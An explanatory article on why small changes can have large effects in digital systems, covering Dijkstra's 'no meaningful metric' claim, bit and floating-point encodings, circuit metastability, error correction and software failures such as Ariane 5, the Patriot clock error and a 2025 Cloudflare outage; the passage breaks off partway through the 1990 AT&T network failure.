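# Discontinuity in digital systems: why small changes can have large effects in software and in learned models

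## What did Dijkstra claim about digital systems?

A digital system stores and processes information as separate symbols, usually bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. An analogue system, such as a mercury thermometer, works with quantities that can take any value within a range. The difference matters to anyone who alters a system and wants to know what will follow. Someone who opens a tap a little further gets a little more water. Someone who alters one character in a program may see no difference at all, or one wrong digit, or a program that no longer runs. Behaviour of this kind often goes by the name of discontinuity: a change that is small by the measure in use leads to a large change in what the system does. (Mathematicians use the word more strictly.)

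The best-known statement of the idea is in Edsger Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and a Turing Award winner, claimed that computing has no meaningful measure of distance under which small changes and small effects go together. How much of this sweeping claim is true depends a good deal on what he meant.

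### The pencil, the violin and the hammer

Dijkstra's manuscript, dated 2 December 1988, is number 1036 in the series of notes he circulated under his initials, EWD. He gave it as a talk in February 1989 at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. Denning, the editor of the association's *Communications*, printed it that December in *Teaching Computing Science* (1989), with critiques by seven colleagues and a closing reply.

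Most of the talk is about education. Dijkstra wanted universities to teach beginners programming as a kind of formal mathematics. He argued that the usual habits of learning would not work because computers are a "radical novelty", something so unlike earlier experience that analogies with familiar things mislead more than they help. He found two such novelties in the computer. The first is its scale, since programmers have to use a single technology to span a ratio of about a billion, from a single bit to a few hundred megabytes. The second is that the computer is the first large-scale digital device.

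Dijkstra thought that most mechanisms respond continuously to whatever affects them, at least over a large range. Pressing a pencil slightly harder makes a slightly thicker line, and a violinist whose finger lands slightly off plays slightly out of tune. Dijkstra regarded earlier machines with digital parts as exceptions. On a typewriter, for example, striking a key produces a Q or a W and never a blend of the two, even though the keys are next to each other.

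Dijkstra's hammer example illustrates how few tests a person needs, unlike the pencil and violin examples, which illustrate small errors that stay small. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, people try it on the smallest and the largest, and if both go in well, they assume the sizes in between will too. Continuity alone would not justify this assumption, since a continuous quantity can dip in the middle of a range and recover. Dijkstra therefore described such behaviour as monotonic as well as continuous, meaning that it moves in only one direction.

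Dijkstra argued that a program, like all digitally encoded information, has the property that the smallest possible perturbation, a change of a single bit, "can have the most drastic consequences". He concluded that computing has "no meaningful metric" under which small changes reliably have small effects, and that it never will have one.

Between those two statements, he added in brackets that redundancy and error correction do not essentially change the picture. He gave no reason, but a code in Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) suggests one. Hamming stored the numbers 0 to 15, which need four bits, in seven bits, and chose the three extra bits so that a machine can locate and undo any single flipped bit. In this code 12 becomes 0111100 and 4 becomes 1001100. These differ in only three places, so if two of those three bits flip in the stored 12, the result is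 one bit away from 4, and the machine wrongly corrects it to 4. The code raises the smallest harmful change from one bit to two, but the harm is as abrupt as before.

Three of the critics in Denning's debate disputed Dijkstra's point about small changes. David Parnas argued that resonance makes older technologies just as sensitive, Richard Hamming said that a single error can be as damaging in ordinary language, and William Scherlis said that designers of large systems aim for a "coarse continuity". In his reply, Dijkstra discussed formal mathematics and did not address these objections.

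### Parnas on why software is unreliable

Parnas was an odd opponent, because he had already made much of the same argument. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the American office planning a missile defence, and sent eight short essays with his letter. In the essay on why software is unreliable, he sorted engineering products into three types (Parnas, 1985, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*).

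Analogue systems have components with infinitely many stable states within a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe their behaviour. Discrete systems have components with a finite number of stable states, and their designers ensure that what happens between those states does not matter. Hybrid systems mix the two. In an electrical circuit with a few diodes, for example, each diode has a small number of operating states and behaves continuously within each.

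Engineers had ways to check continuous, discrete and hybrid systems. Parnas wrote that a system described by continuous functions can hold "no hidden surprises", because small changes in the inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in the outputs. The engineer tests that the components stay within their operating range and uses mathematics to analyze the rest. Discrete systems built before computers had few states, so engineers could test every state. For a hybrid system, they could list the operating states and apply continuous mathematics within each one.

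Computers changed this arrangement, though less in their hardware than one might expect. Ten two-way switches have 1,024 joint settings, few enough to test one by one, but a hundred switches have more than $10^{30}$. Manufacturers avoid this problem by building hardware from many copies of very small circuits, so they can test one circuit exhaustively and rely on the repetition. Parnas noted that design errors in hardware do occur, but usually in the parts that do not repeat.

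Software has hardly any of this sort of repetition. A programmer who needs the same operation a thousand times writes it once and calls it a thousand times, so the program text consists mostly of parts that differ. Parnas wrote that software has orders of magnitude more states than the non-repetitive parts of a computer, and that the functions describing software are not continuous. He thought it would help somewhat to divide programs into small modules and to use logic where older engineers used calculus, but that the underlying difference would remain however much technology improved.

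Parnas argued from the structure of digital systems. He had long experience of military software but gave no measurements of how often a small change in an input disrupts a program. He also described analogue systems somewhat too generously, as the definitions show.

### Distance, continuity and steepness

A metric is a rule that gives a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two things of a kind. It has to meet three conditions. The distance is zero for identical things and only for them. It is the same in both directions, $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$. And a detour never shortens it:

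$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y)+d(y,z).$$

Mathematicians call this last condition the triangle inequality. The ordinary difference between two numbers is a metric. For example, the distance from 2 to 9 is 7, and the route through 12 is 10 + 3 = 13 long.

A function $f$ is continuous at $x$ if its output stays as close to $f(x)$ as we like whenever the input stays close enough to $x$. In symbols, for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a margin $\delta>0$ such that $d(x,y)<\delta$ guarantees $d(f(x),f(y))<\varepsilon$, where $d$ is distance, which may be measured differently for inputs and outputs. For example, squaring 3 gives 9, and keeping the input within 0.016 of 3 keeps the output within 0.1 of 9. A stricter tolerance only requires a smaller margin. A rule that gives 0 for every number below 3 and 1 from 3 upward is discontinuous at 3 in the strict sense, because inputs below 3, however close,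 give an output that differs by 1 from the output at 3.

Nothing in this definition limits how tiny the margin may have to be. For that one needs the Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that the output never moves more than $K$ times as far as the input:

$$d(f(x),f(y)) \le K\,d(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Tripling a number has $K=3$, so an input error of 0.2 becomes an output error of 0.6. Multiplying by a million is also continuous, but it turns an input error of 0.001 into an output error of 1,000. Parnas promised the engineer that a small change in the input would change the output by a correspondingly small amount, which requires a modest Lipschitz constant and not just continuity.

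### What "meaningful" has to mean

A metric for digital things had existed for nearly forty years when Dijkstra gave his talk. Hamming defined the distance between two equally long strings of bits as the number of positions at which they differ, and pointed out that it meets the conditions for a metric. For example, the strings 001, 010, 100 and 111 each lie at distance two from the others. One can picture three-bit strings as corners of a cube, and longer strings as corners of a cube in more dimensions. The distance is then the smallest number of edges between two corners.

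Hamming distance also shows why the strict sense of continuity is of little use here. Two different strings are always at least 1 apart, so if the margin $\delta$ is one half, the only string within it is the original, and the output cannot change. Every function on bit strings is therefore continuous, however erratic. Each also has a Lipschitz constant, since a finite set of strings has only finitely many outputs. The size of that constant is more informative. For a program that reads eight bits as an ordinary binary number, it is 128, because flipping the leftmost bit changes 0 to 128.

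The claim therefore depends on the word "meaningful". Dijkstra explained his reasoning in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992), after someone challenged the sentence in a private communication. He considered a store of $n$ bits, with a metric on the values it can hold, and took the flip of one bit as the smallest possible change. Suppose that small changes have small effects, so that one flip never moves the value by more than 1. Any configuration is at most $n$ flips from any other, so by the triangle inequality no two values can be more than $n$ apart.

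With eight bits, this means that no two values are more than 8 apart. But eight bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 255, and those two ends are 255 apart. Some bits must therefore carry more weight than others, which explains the title of the note. All bits would carry equal weight if the value were the number of 1s in the store, because each flip would then change it by exactly 1. That encoding needs 255 bits where the usual one needs eight, and more than four billion bits for the numbers that normally fit in 32. Dijkstra explained that his "never" holds for as long as people decline to use an exponential amount of storage when a linear amount is enough.

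The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than Dijkstra's 1988 sentence seems to say. He wrote that "meaningful" was meant to imply the triangle inequality. If that were the only condition, the sentence would be false, because Hamming distance satisfies the triangle inequality and flipping one bit moves a string by exactly 1. The argument also depends on the premise that the distance between values should be free to grow with the number of values, as ordinary differences do. Hardly anyone would object to this premise for stored numbers, but for programs, where the effect of a change is a change in behaviour, it is much less clear what the right distance is or whether it has to grow like that.

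### Changes to what?

Dijkstra's examples also mix three kinds of change. Pressing harder on a pencil resembles an input change, a change to the data a system receives. Changing one bit of a program is a program change, a term that here includes changes to configuration. The store in his 1992 example undergoes a state change, a change to the values a system holds while it runs. Jacques Cohen, another critic in Denning's debate, summarised the claim as one about minuscule changes to programs, whereas Parnas had written about inputs.

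Whether a program is sensitive to small changes depends on whether the change is to its input, its code or the data it holds in memory. Suppose a program adds up a thousand temperature readings and divides the total by a thousand. Raising one reading by a degree raises the average by only a thousandth of a degree. Replacing the division sign with a multiplication sign makes the answer a million times too large. If the bit that holds the sign of the total is flipped just before the division, an average of 15 degrees becomes minus 15.

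Hamming was thinking about state changes when he began his work on codes. He noted that a fault in a telephone exchange spoils only a few calls, but calculation in a digital computer usually follows one long path through the same equipment, so an undetected failure invalidates everything after it.

### Three readings of the claim

Even with the kind of change settled, Dijkstra's passage supports claims of very different strength.

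The existence reading of Dijkstra's claim is that some small changes have large effects. It fits his use of "can" when discussing single bits, and one example is enough to establish it. The frequency reading is that small changes usually have large effects. Dijkstra never wrote this or gave a rate, but a reader could easily come away from the talk believing it and expect any edit to wreck a program. The impossibility reading is that no useful metric can ever relate the size of a change to the size of its effect. This is what the words "no meaningful metric" and "never" express, and it is the reading Dijkstra defended in 1992.

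The existence reading does not imply any of the stronger claims. A program might still work after 99 out of 100 random edits and fail completely after the other one. A large effect from a one-bit change is evidence against measuring the size of a change by counting bits, but a better measure might class that change as large.

Each reading therefore needs different evidence. A software failure that investigators trace to a tiny change supports the existence reading. Even a hundred such failures provide little evidence about how often tiny changes have large effects, because people rarely report the changes that did no harm. The same is true of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, because people find them by looking for them.

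To learn how often small changes alter a system's behavior, experimenters have to count cases. They can flip bits at random in a running program, or produce mutants (copies of a program with one small deliberate edit each), and record how many behave differently. With a language model, they can slightly change the wording of a prompt, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the way the machine executes the model, and compare the answers. The rates they find will depend on which changes they sample and what they count as a different answer.

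If Dijkstra meant that no useful metric can tie the size of a change to the size of its effect, his claim needs a proof, because counting cases cannot establish it. A single such metric would refute it. Neural networks are an obvious place to look for one, since they consist mostly of continuous functions and mathematicians can bound their Lipschitz constants.

The frequency and impossibility readings matter to testing in different ways. Testers need only a fair sample of cases to estimate how often a system will fail in use. But if they want to infer from the cases they tried how the system will behave in others, they need some known relation between neighbouring cases. People reason this way about a hammer when they try it on some nails and conclude that it will work on others.

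## Why can changing one bit have a large effect?

The electronics inside a computer are analogue. Voltages rise and fall smoothly, and a slight disturbance changes them only slightly. The computer's behaviour can still change abruptly because engineers build circuits that push every voltage towards one of two levels, and programmers give those levels very different meanings.

### Restoring the signal

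*The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, explains why engineers do this. Suppose a circuit represents the brightness of a point in a picture by a voltage between 0 and 1, and passes it through a chain of blocks that should each copy it exactly. But every real block adds a small error. A voltage of 0.52 that should have been 0.50 looks the same as a correct 0.52, so no later block can remove the error. The errors accumulate along the chain and blur the picture.

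A digital circuit represents 0 and 1 with two ranges of voltage. The inverter described in the notes, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, treats an input of up to 1 volt as a 0 and an input of 3 volts or more as a 1. Its output has to stay within tighter limits, at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1. The half-volt difference on each side is the noise margin. If a 0 leaves one inverter at 0.5 volts and picks up 0.4 volts of noise on the way to the next, it arrives at 0.9 volts and still counts as a 0. The second inverter then outputs a 1 of at least 3.5 volts, so the noise isn't passed on.

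A circuit that removes small differences near 0 and 1 must magnify small differences somewhere in between. As the input rises 2 volts, from 1 to 3, the output has to fall by at least 3 volts, from 3.5 or more to 0.5 or less, so somewhere in that range the output must change at least 1.5 times as fast as the input. The same holds for any digital circuit with noise margins, because they make the gap between the two output levels wider than the gap between the two input thresholds. In a chain of such circuits the magnifications multiply, and the overall response soon becomes almost a step.

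### Deciding near the threshold

Designers keep ordinary signals out of the middle range by reading a wire only after its voltage has settled. They cannot do this for a signal from outside, such as a key press, because it may change just as the computer reads it. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no design can remove this difficulty completely. The title comes from an old puzzle about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

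Lamport put the bales at positions 0 and 1 and wrote $A_t(x)$ for the position, after $t$ seconds, of an ass that starts at $x$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0)=0$ and $A_t(1)=1$. If $A_t(x)$ is a continuous function of $x$, it takes every value between 0 and 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. So however large $t$ is, there is a range of starting points from which the ass is still between the bales after $t$ seconds. Lamport concluded that a discrete decision based on a continuous range of inputs "cannot be made within a bounded length of time".

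Giving the ass a rule, such as going left whenever it cannot decide, is a common suggestion that doesn't solve the problem, because the ass has the same difficulty deciding whether it is undecided. Lamport argued that random vibration doesn't solve it either, because vibration is as likely to push a randomly placed ass into the balance point as out of it. His argument relies only on continuity, which he thought was secure in classical physics but less clear in quantum physics.

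In a computer where 0 volts means 0 and 5 volts means 1, an undecided circuit might put out 2.5 volts. Some of the circuits that receive it may read a 0 and others a 1, so that different parts of the machine act on different answers. Engineers call the undecided condition metastability. Their remedy is to wait, and it works well because of how the voltage leaves the balance point. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, gives the equation

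$$V(t)=V_0\,e^{t/\tau},$$

where $V_0$ is the initial distance from balance and $\tau$ is a constant of the circuit, about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in one fast chip. A start a thousand times closer to balance takes only about seven times $\tau$ longer to settle. The probability that the circuit is still undecided after a time $t$ falls as $e^{-t/\tau}$. For that chip, Ginosar calculated that a wait of one nanosecond gives an average of $4\times10^{29}$ years between failures.

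Designs that allow less time for a signal to settle fail much sooner. In an example from the University of Washington's *Metastability*, doubling a clock from 10 to 20 megahertz cuts the settling time available from 95 to 45 nanoseconds, and the average time between failures drops from 25 million years to 1.33 seconds. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare recommends holding the signal in a second storage element for a clock cycle, which can reduce failures from one every few hours to one every few years or decades.

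The sharp step between 0 and 1 is thus an approximation to a steep but continuous slope. In a well-designed machine, the approximation is so good that one can usually treat a bit as simply 0 or 1. The remaining causes of large effects would exist even if the hardware were perfect.

### Bits with different weights

Computers commonly store a whole number in 32 bits. The lowest bit is worth 1, and each bit above it is worth twice the one before, up to $2^{30}$. The highest bit is worth $-2^{31}$, which allows negative numbers. The number 5 has the bits worth 4 and 1 switched on and all the others off. Flipping one bit adds or subtracts what that bit is worth.

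Computers usually store numbers with fractions in a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation. In the 32-bit version, called single precision, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent $E$ and 23 bits give a fraction $f$. An ordinary number has the size $1.f \times 2^{E-127}$. For 1.0, the exponent is 127, or 01111111 in binary, and the fraction bits are all zero. Flipping the exponent's first bit changes it to 11111111, or 255. The University of North Dakota's *IEEE 754 Encoding* shows that the format reserves this exponent, with fraction bits that are all zero, for infinity, so the flip turns 1.0 into infinity.

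| Number stored | Bit flipped | Number afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lowest | 4 |
| 5 | Second highest | 1,073,741,829 |
| 5 | Highest | −2,147,483,643 |
| 1.0 | Lowest fraction bit | about 1.00000012 |
| 1.0 | Highest fraction bit | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | Highest exponent bit | Infinity |

The damage also depends on the number's value. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 2.0 gives 0, because the stored exponent of 2.0 is 128, or 10000000 in binary, and the flip leaves every bit of the number at 0.

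A random flip will often hit a bit that contributes little to a number's value. Lowery (2013), in *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic*, found that if every bit of a 64-bit floating-point number is equally likely to flip, the chance that the number changes by less than one part in a hundred billion is above 25%. Elliott, in *Model Driven Analysis of Faulty IEEE-754 Scalars*, found that the expected error is either small or extremely large, and is large about 10% of the time. *Quantifying the Impact of Single Bit Flips on Floating Point Arithmetic* shows that the expected error depends strongly on the exponent's bit pattern, so programmers can influence it by how they scale their data. These findings cover errors in numbers and simple arithmetic, not errors in the results of a whole program.

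Engineers accept heavy bits because they add precision with little extra hardware. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann compared the analogue and digital computing machines then in use. Builders of analogue machines could easily reach a precision of one part in a thousand, but one in a hundred thousand was very difficult and one in a million impossible. Builders of digital machines could increase precision just by adding a decimal place, and going from ten places to eleven made the machine about 10 per cent larger. That extra place makes the machine ten times as precise, but it also makes its heaviest digit ten times as heavy relative to its lightest. Dijkstra described the same trade-off in his 1992 note on heavy bits.

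### Values that select what happens next

Programs also use values to choose between alternatives, and then the size of a change in the value may have little to do with the size of its effect. For example, a shop might charge 6 euros for delivery on orders below 50 euros and deliver all other orders free. Its program contains a branch, a point where it takes one of two paths depending on a condition. Taking one cent off a 50-euro order switches the program to the other path and raises the bill by 5.99 euros.

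A branch does not always make a program's output jump. A program that computes the absolute value of a number $x$ returns $-x$ when $x$ is negative and $x$ otherwise. Both paths give the same answer at zero, so the output does not jump there. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program's paths meet in this way.

Changing one bit of a memory address can also make a program read the wrong data. A computer numbers the cells of its memory and finds data by number. If a program looks up customer 4 instead of customer 5, it gets someone else's name and debts, because records at adjacent addresses can be unrelated. Flipping one of the more significant bits may produce an address outside the program's memory, and the operating system will then usually stop the program.

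Instructions are numbers too. On x86 processors, the family in most personal computers, the byte 01110100 means "jump if equal" and 01110101 means "jump if not equal". Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one and uses "jump if equal" to reach the code that opens an account. Flipping the last bit of that byte opens the account to anyone who enters a wrong password. The two codes differ by only one bit because the processor's designers used the last bit to mark the opposite condition.

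### Shared data and repetition

An error does more harm when many calculations use the same stored value. If a company stores its tax rate in one place and a thousand invoices use it, one flipped bit in the rate makes all of them wrong. Programmers store such values once because a thousand separate copies would be hard to keep consistent.

Repeating a calculation can make an error grow or shrink. A program that doubles a number thirty times turns an initial error of 1 into an error of more than a billion. In contrast, a standard way to find the square root of 2 is to guess a value $x$ and repeatedly replace it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. If a fault changes the working value from 1.5 to 100, nine more steps bring it back to within a hundred-thousandth of the right answer, 1.41421. If the fault instead flips the sign bit, changing 1.5 to −1.5, the same steps settle on the negative root,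 −1.41421, and further repetition will never correct it. The second error is smaller, but it persists because it crosses zero, which separates the starting values that lead to the positive root from those that lead to the negative one.

Von Neumann thought that long chains of dependent steps set computing apart from other technology. Radar, for example, also needs an enormous number of steps, but most of them repeat the same measurement to bring out the signal, so one mistake affects only a small fraction of the result. In a computing machine, he said, "any error can vitiate the result in its entirety", though he estimated that this was true of only nearly 30 per cent of steps. He did not say where the estimate came from, and only measurements on running programs can show how often the effects of an error disappear.

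### Sensitivity by design

Some programs have to be as sensitive as possible to changes in their input. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about 128 of the output bits, as if a coin toss decided whether to flip each one. The number of changed bits falls between 112 and 144 about 95% of the time.

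People compare such fingerprints to check that nobody has tampered with a file. If small edits made small changes to the fingerprint, a forger could edit a false contract step by step, keeping the changes that brought its fingerprint closer to that of the real one, until the two matched. With SHA-256, each edit produces an apparently unrelated fingerprint, so the forger can't tell which edits help.

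Hash functions are deliberately designed so that flipping one bit of the input scrambles the output. SHA-256 cuts the file into blocks and puts each through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining. Each round computes new values for only two of the eight 32-bit words in its working memory and copies the other six into new positions, so a difference needs several rounds to reach all eight. Programs for payroll or word processing have no such mixing steps, and one flipped bit is not generally enough to scramble their output.

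### What error correction can repair

Dijkstra's remark that error correction does not essentially change the picture is partly right. Hamming's seven-bit code makes the wrong correction when two bits flip. But Hamming showed that with one more check bit, a machine can detect two flips, though not repair them, and can then stop instead of continuing with a wrong value. Server memory often uses a code of this kind, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

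Voting offers similar protection for calculations. If three circuits each give a wrong answer once in a thousand times, independently of each other, the majority answer is wrong only about three times in a million. But voting alone is not enough over a long calculation, according to UC San Diego lecture slides on a voting scheme of von Neumann's. Even when most copies are right at first, the errors among them can build up through successive gates until the output is wrong. The scheme therefore includes a restoring stage after each operation, which does for a group of signals what an inverter does for a single voltage.

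Check bits and redundant computers don't help if the instruction was wrong from the start. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than", the memory computes its check bits from the wrong instruction. If a bit of that instruction later flips, error correction restores the programmer's mistake. Three computers running the same faulty program will all produce the same wrong answer. To find the mistake, someone needs separate information about what the program should do, such as a case with a known answer.

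The remark therefore holds for program changes, because an edited program is as valid as the original. It is weaker for accidental state changes. Any error-correcting code fails on some small group of bit flips, so drastic consequences remain possible, but a good code makes them far rarer. That is an essential change for anyone who wants to know how often a machine will fail.

### Resonance, language and chaos

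Dijkstra thought this sensitivity was new with digital machines, and Parnas's counterexample in the debate that Denning published was resonance. Every structure has natural frequencies at which it tends to vibrate, and a push that repeats at one of them builds up a large motion. For a simple vibrating structure, the motion is larger than the bend that a steady push of the same strength would cause, by the factor

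$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2+(2\zeta r)^2}},$$

where $r$ is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency and $\zeta$ measures the damping. With light damping, $\zeta=0.01$, the factor is about 10 at $r=0.95$ and 50 at $r=1$. A change of some 5 per cent in frequency makes the motion five times as large, which may be enough to break something.

Resonance is a good objection to the idea, which Parnas encouraged in 1985, that small changes to analogue machines always have small effects. But resonance differs from a flipped instruction bit because the response remains continuous, and engineers can work out where the peak lies and flatten it by adding damping. Programmers have no general equivalent of damping that would make instructions whose encodings differ by one bit do similar things.

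Hamming's counterexample was ordinary language. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one letter. But written language also consists of separate symbols, and Dijkstra had attributed the property to all digitally encoded information. Hamming's example is therefore better evidence that the problem is old than that it doesn't exist. Readers and machines also treat errors differently. Someone who reads "The bridge is nox safe" will notice the error and probably check the bridge, whereas a processor carries out any valid instruction it receives.

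Chaos is perhaps a closer comparison. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they dominate, even though every step is continuous. A simple example is repeatedly replacing a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. A small difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step on average, so values that differ by one part in ten million are typically almost unrelated after about two dozen steps. A single step multiplies a difference by at most four, which is a modest Lipschitz constant. The constant for $n$ steps is $4^n$, which exceeds a million at ten steps.

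The undecided circuit behaves similarly, since its distance from balance also grows exponentially until the voltage reaches one of its two levels. Instability of this kind is common in nature, and digital circuits make use of it. A weather forecaster can predict further ahead by measuring the starting conditions more precisely, and under the rule $4x(1-x)$ a tenfold gain in precision adds three or four steps. But someone who changes an instruction can't delay the effect by making a smaller change, because one bit is already the smallest change possible, and its full effect can appear at the next step.

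## What do well-documented software failures show?

Small changes have caused large software failures, and six of these between 1990 and 2025 were documented in enough detail to reconstruct. In each, the trigger, the event that set off the failure, would have been harmless in a sound system. It did damage because the system already contained a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until particular conditions arise. The scale of the damage depended on how many machines shared the fault and how quickly the trigger reached them.

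### Numbers that outgrew a limit

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 39 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. It carried two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, which measured its orientation and movement. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the breakup to software in these units that was reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

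One routine in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on earlier Ariane rockets this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed safely below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds into the launch sequence the number became too large to convert.

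The units' specification required the processor to report the failure and shut down after any error of this kind. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

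It is hard to say which change was small here, because the software had hardly changed but the rocket around it had changed a great deal. The conversion caused the abrupt failure, since it works for every value up to the limit and stops the computer just beyond it. The routine would have shut off about ten seconds later, so a rocket that gained horizontal speed more slowly might have flown safely with the same fault.

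Programmers had looked for such conversions. They found seven variables at risk and protected four, leaving three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody had checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. It also thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead of shutting down. The standby unit gave no protection because it ran the same program. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures.

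Almost thirty years later, another fixed limit brought down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables that they could already read. Every five minutes, a program asked this database for the columns of a particular table, without specifying which part of the database to search. After the change, the results also included duplicate columns from the underlying tables.

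The program used the answer to write a file of "features", the traits of a web request that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a bot sent it. The software that read the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software raised an error that no code handled and stopped. Visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages for about three hours, and the last services recovered after almost six. Cloudflare wrote in one place that the file had doubled and in another that it had more than doubled. If the figure of 60 is right, though, the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed 200.

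Cloudflare was also running an older version of the same software, which kept running when it received the oversized file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had told it to block bots were therefore likely to block human visitors too. The Ariane board wanted guidance units to keep sending data after an error, but a program that continues with a wrong value can also cause harm. If Cloudflare had checked the file's size before sending it out, both versions would have kept using the old file. Cloudflare has since promised to check files that its own systems generate as strictly as files from users.

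### An error that grew by the hour

The failure of an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf War began with a much smaller error, which could have been calculated in advance. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. The battery that should have defended the area never fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the American government for Congress, found a fault in how the battery's software handled time.

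The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. It begins 0.000110011 and repeats the group 0011 forever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that keeping the first 23 digits after the point gives

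$$0.1\times(1-2^{-20}) \approx 0.0999999046.$$

The clock therefore lost a little less than a ten-millionth of a second at each tick. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so by then the error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.3433 \text{ seconds}.$$

After detecting a possible Scud, the radar used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a "range gate", the region of the air where it should look for the missile next. An error in the time moved the gate. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives the following figures.

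| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The outcome is the same at either speed. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, and the system lost its target at 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, by which time the shift was about 250 per cent.

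Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer makes both times too small by one part in a million, the difference between them is also wrong by only one part in a million. He learned that programmers had recently added a more accurate way of converting clock time, so that the Patriot could cope with fast missiles. The program needed the conversion in about half a dozen places, and they had not inserted the new routine in all of them. The computer could then subtract an old-style time $T_1$ from an accurate time $T_2$:

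$$T_2 - T_1(1-2^{-20}) = (T_2-T_1) + 2^{-20}\,T_1.$$

The last term no longer cancels, and it depends on how long the system has been running, so a change that made one calculation more accurate made the whole system less accurate. Skeel did not name his source for this part of his account, but it explains why such a slight error in the clock's rate mattered, which GAO's figures do not.

The error grew steadily, moving the gate about seven metres an hour from the start, and the failure came when the target passed the gate's edge. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, use the term "unstable test" for a condition that can come out differently in a computer's rounded arithmetic than in exact arithmetic. In their example, a program adds 2 to any number up to 2 and leaves larger numbers unchanged. An input of exactly 2 should give 4, but if an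 earlier rounding error has made it slightly larger, the program gives slightly more than 2. Their method automatically bounds the size of such jumps. They also mention an F-22 fighter that nearly crashed in 2007 after crossing the international date line, because its software handled the change of date badly.

The Army could have predicted the failure because the Patriot's error grew at a steady rate. Once the Israeli measurements reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February, officials could have multiplied eight hours by two and a half to get the limit of 20 hours. They didn't, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Corrected software was released on 16 February but reached Dhahran on the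 26th, a day too late. Even a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers because, as Skeel mentioned, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Faults that waited for particular data

The Patriot's error was present from the moment the system started. In three other cases, the faulty code caused no harm for weeks or months, until it received a particular kind of data.

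AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States had such a fault for about a month. On 15 January 1990, a New York switch (a computer that routes calls) had a minor hardware problem. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990), a copy of AT&T's official account posted to an online forum, describes what followed. The switch signalled its neighbours to send it no calls, then paused for four to six seconds to recover. When it started sending calls again, each neighbour began to update its records to show that New York was back. For several seconds during this update, a software flaw left the neighbour's processor vulnerable. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged the processor's data and forced it to restart. A duplicate processor took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls disabled that one too.

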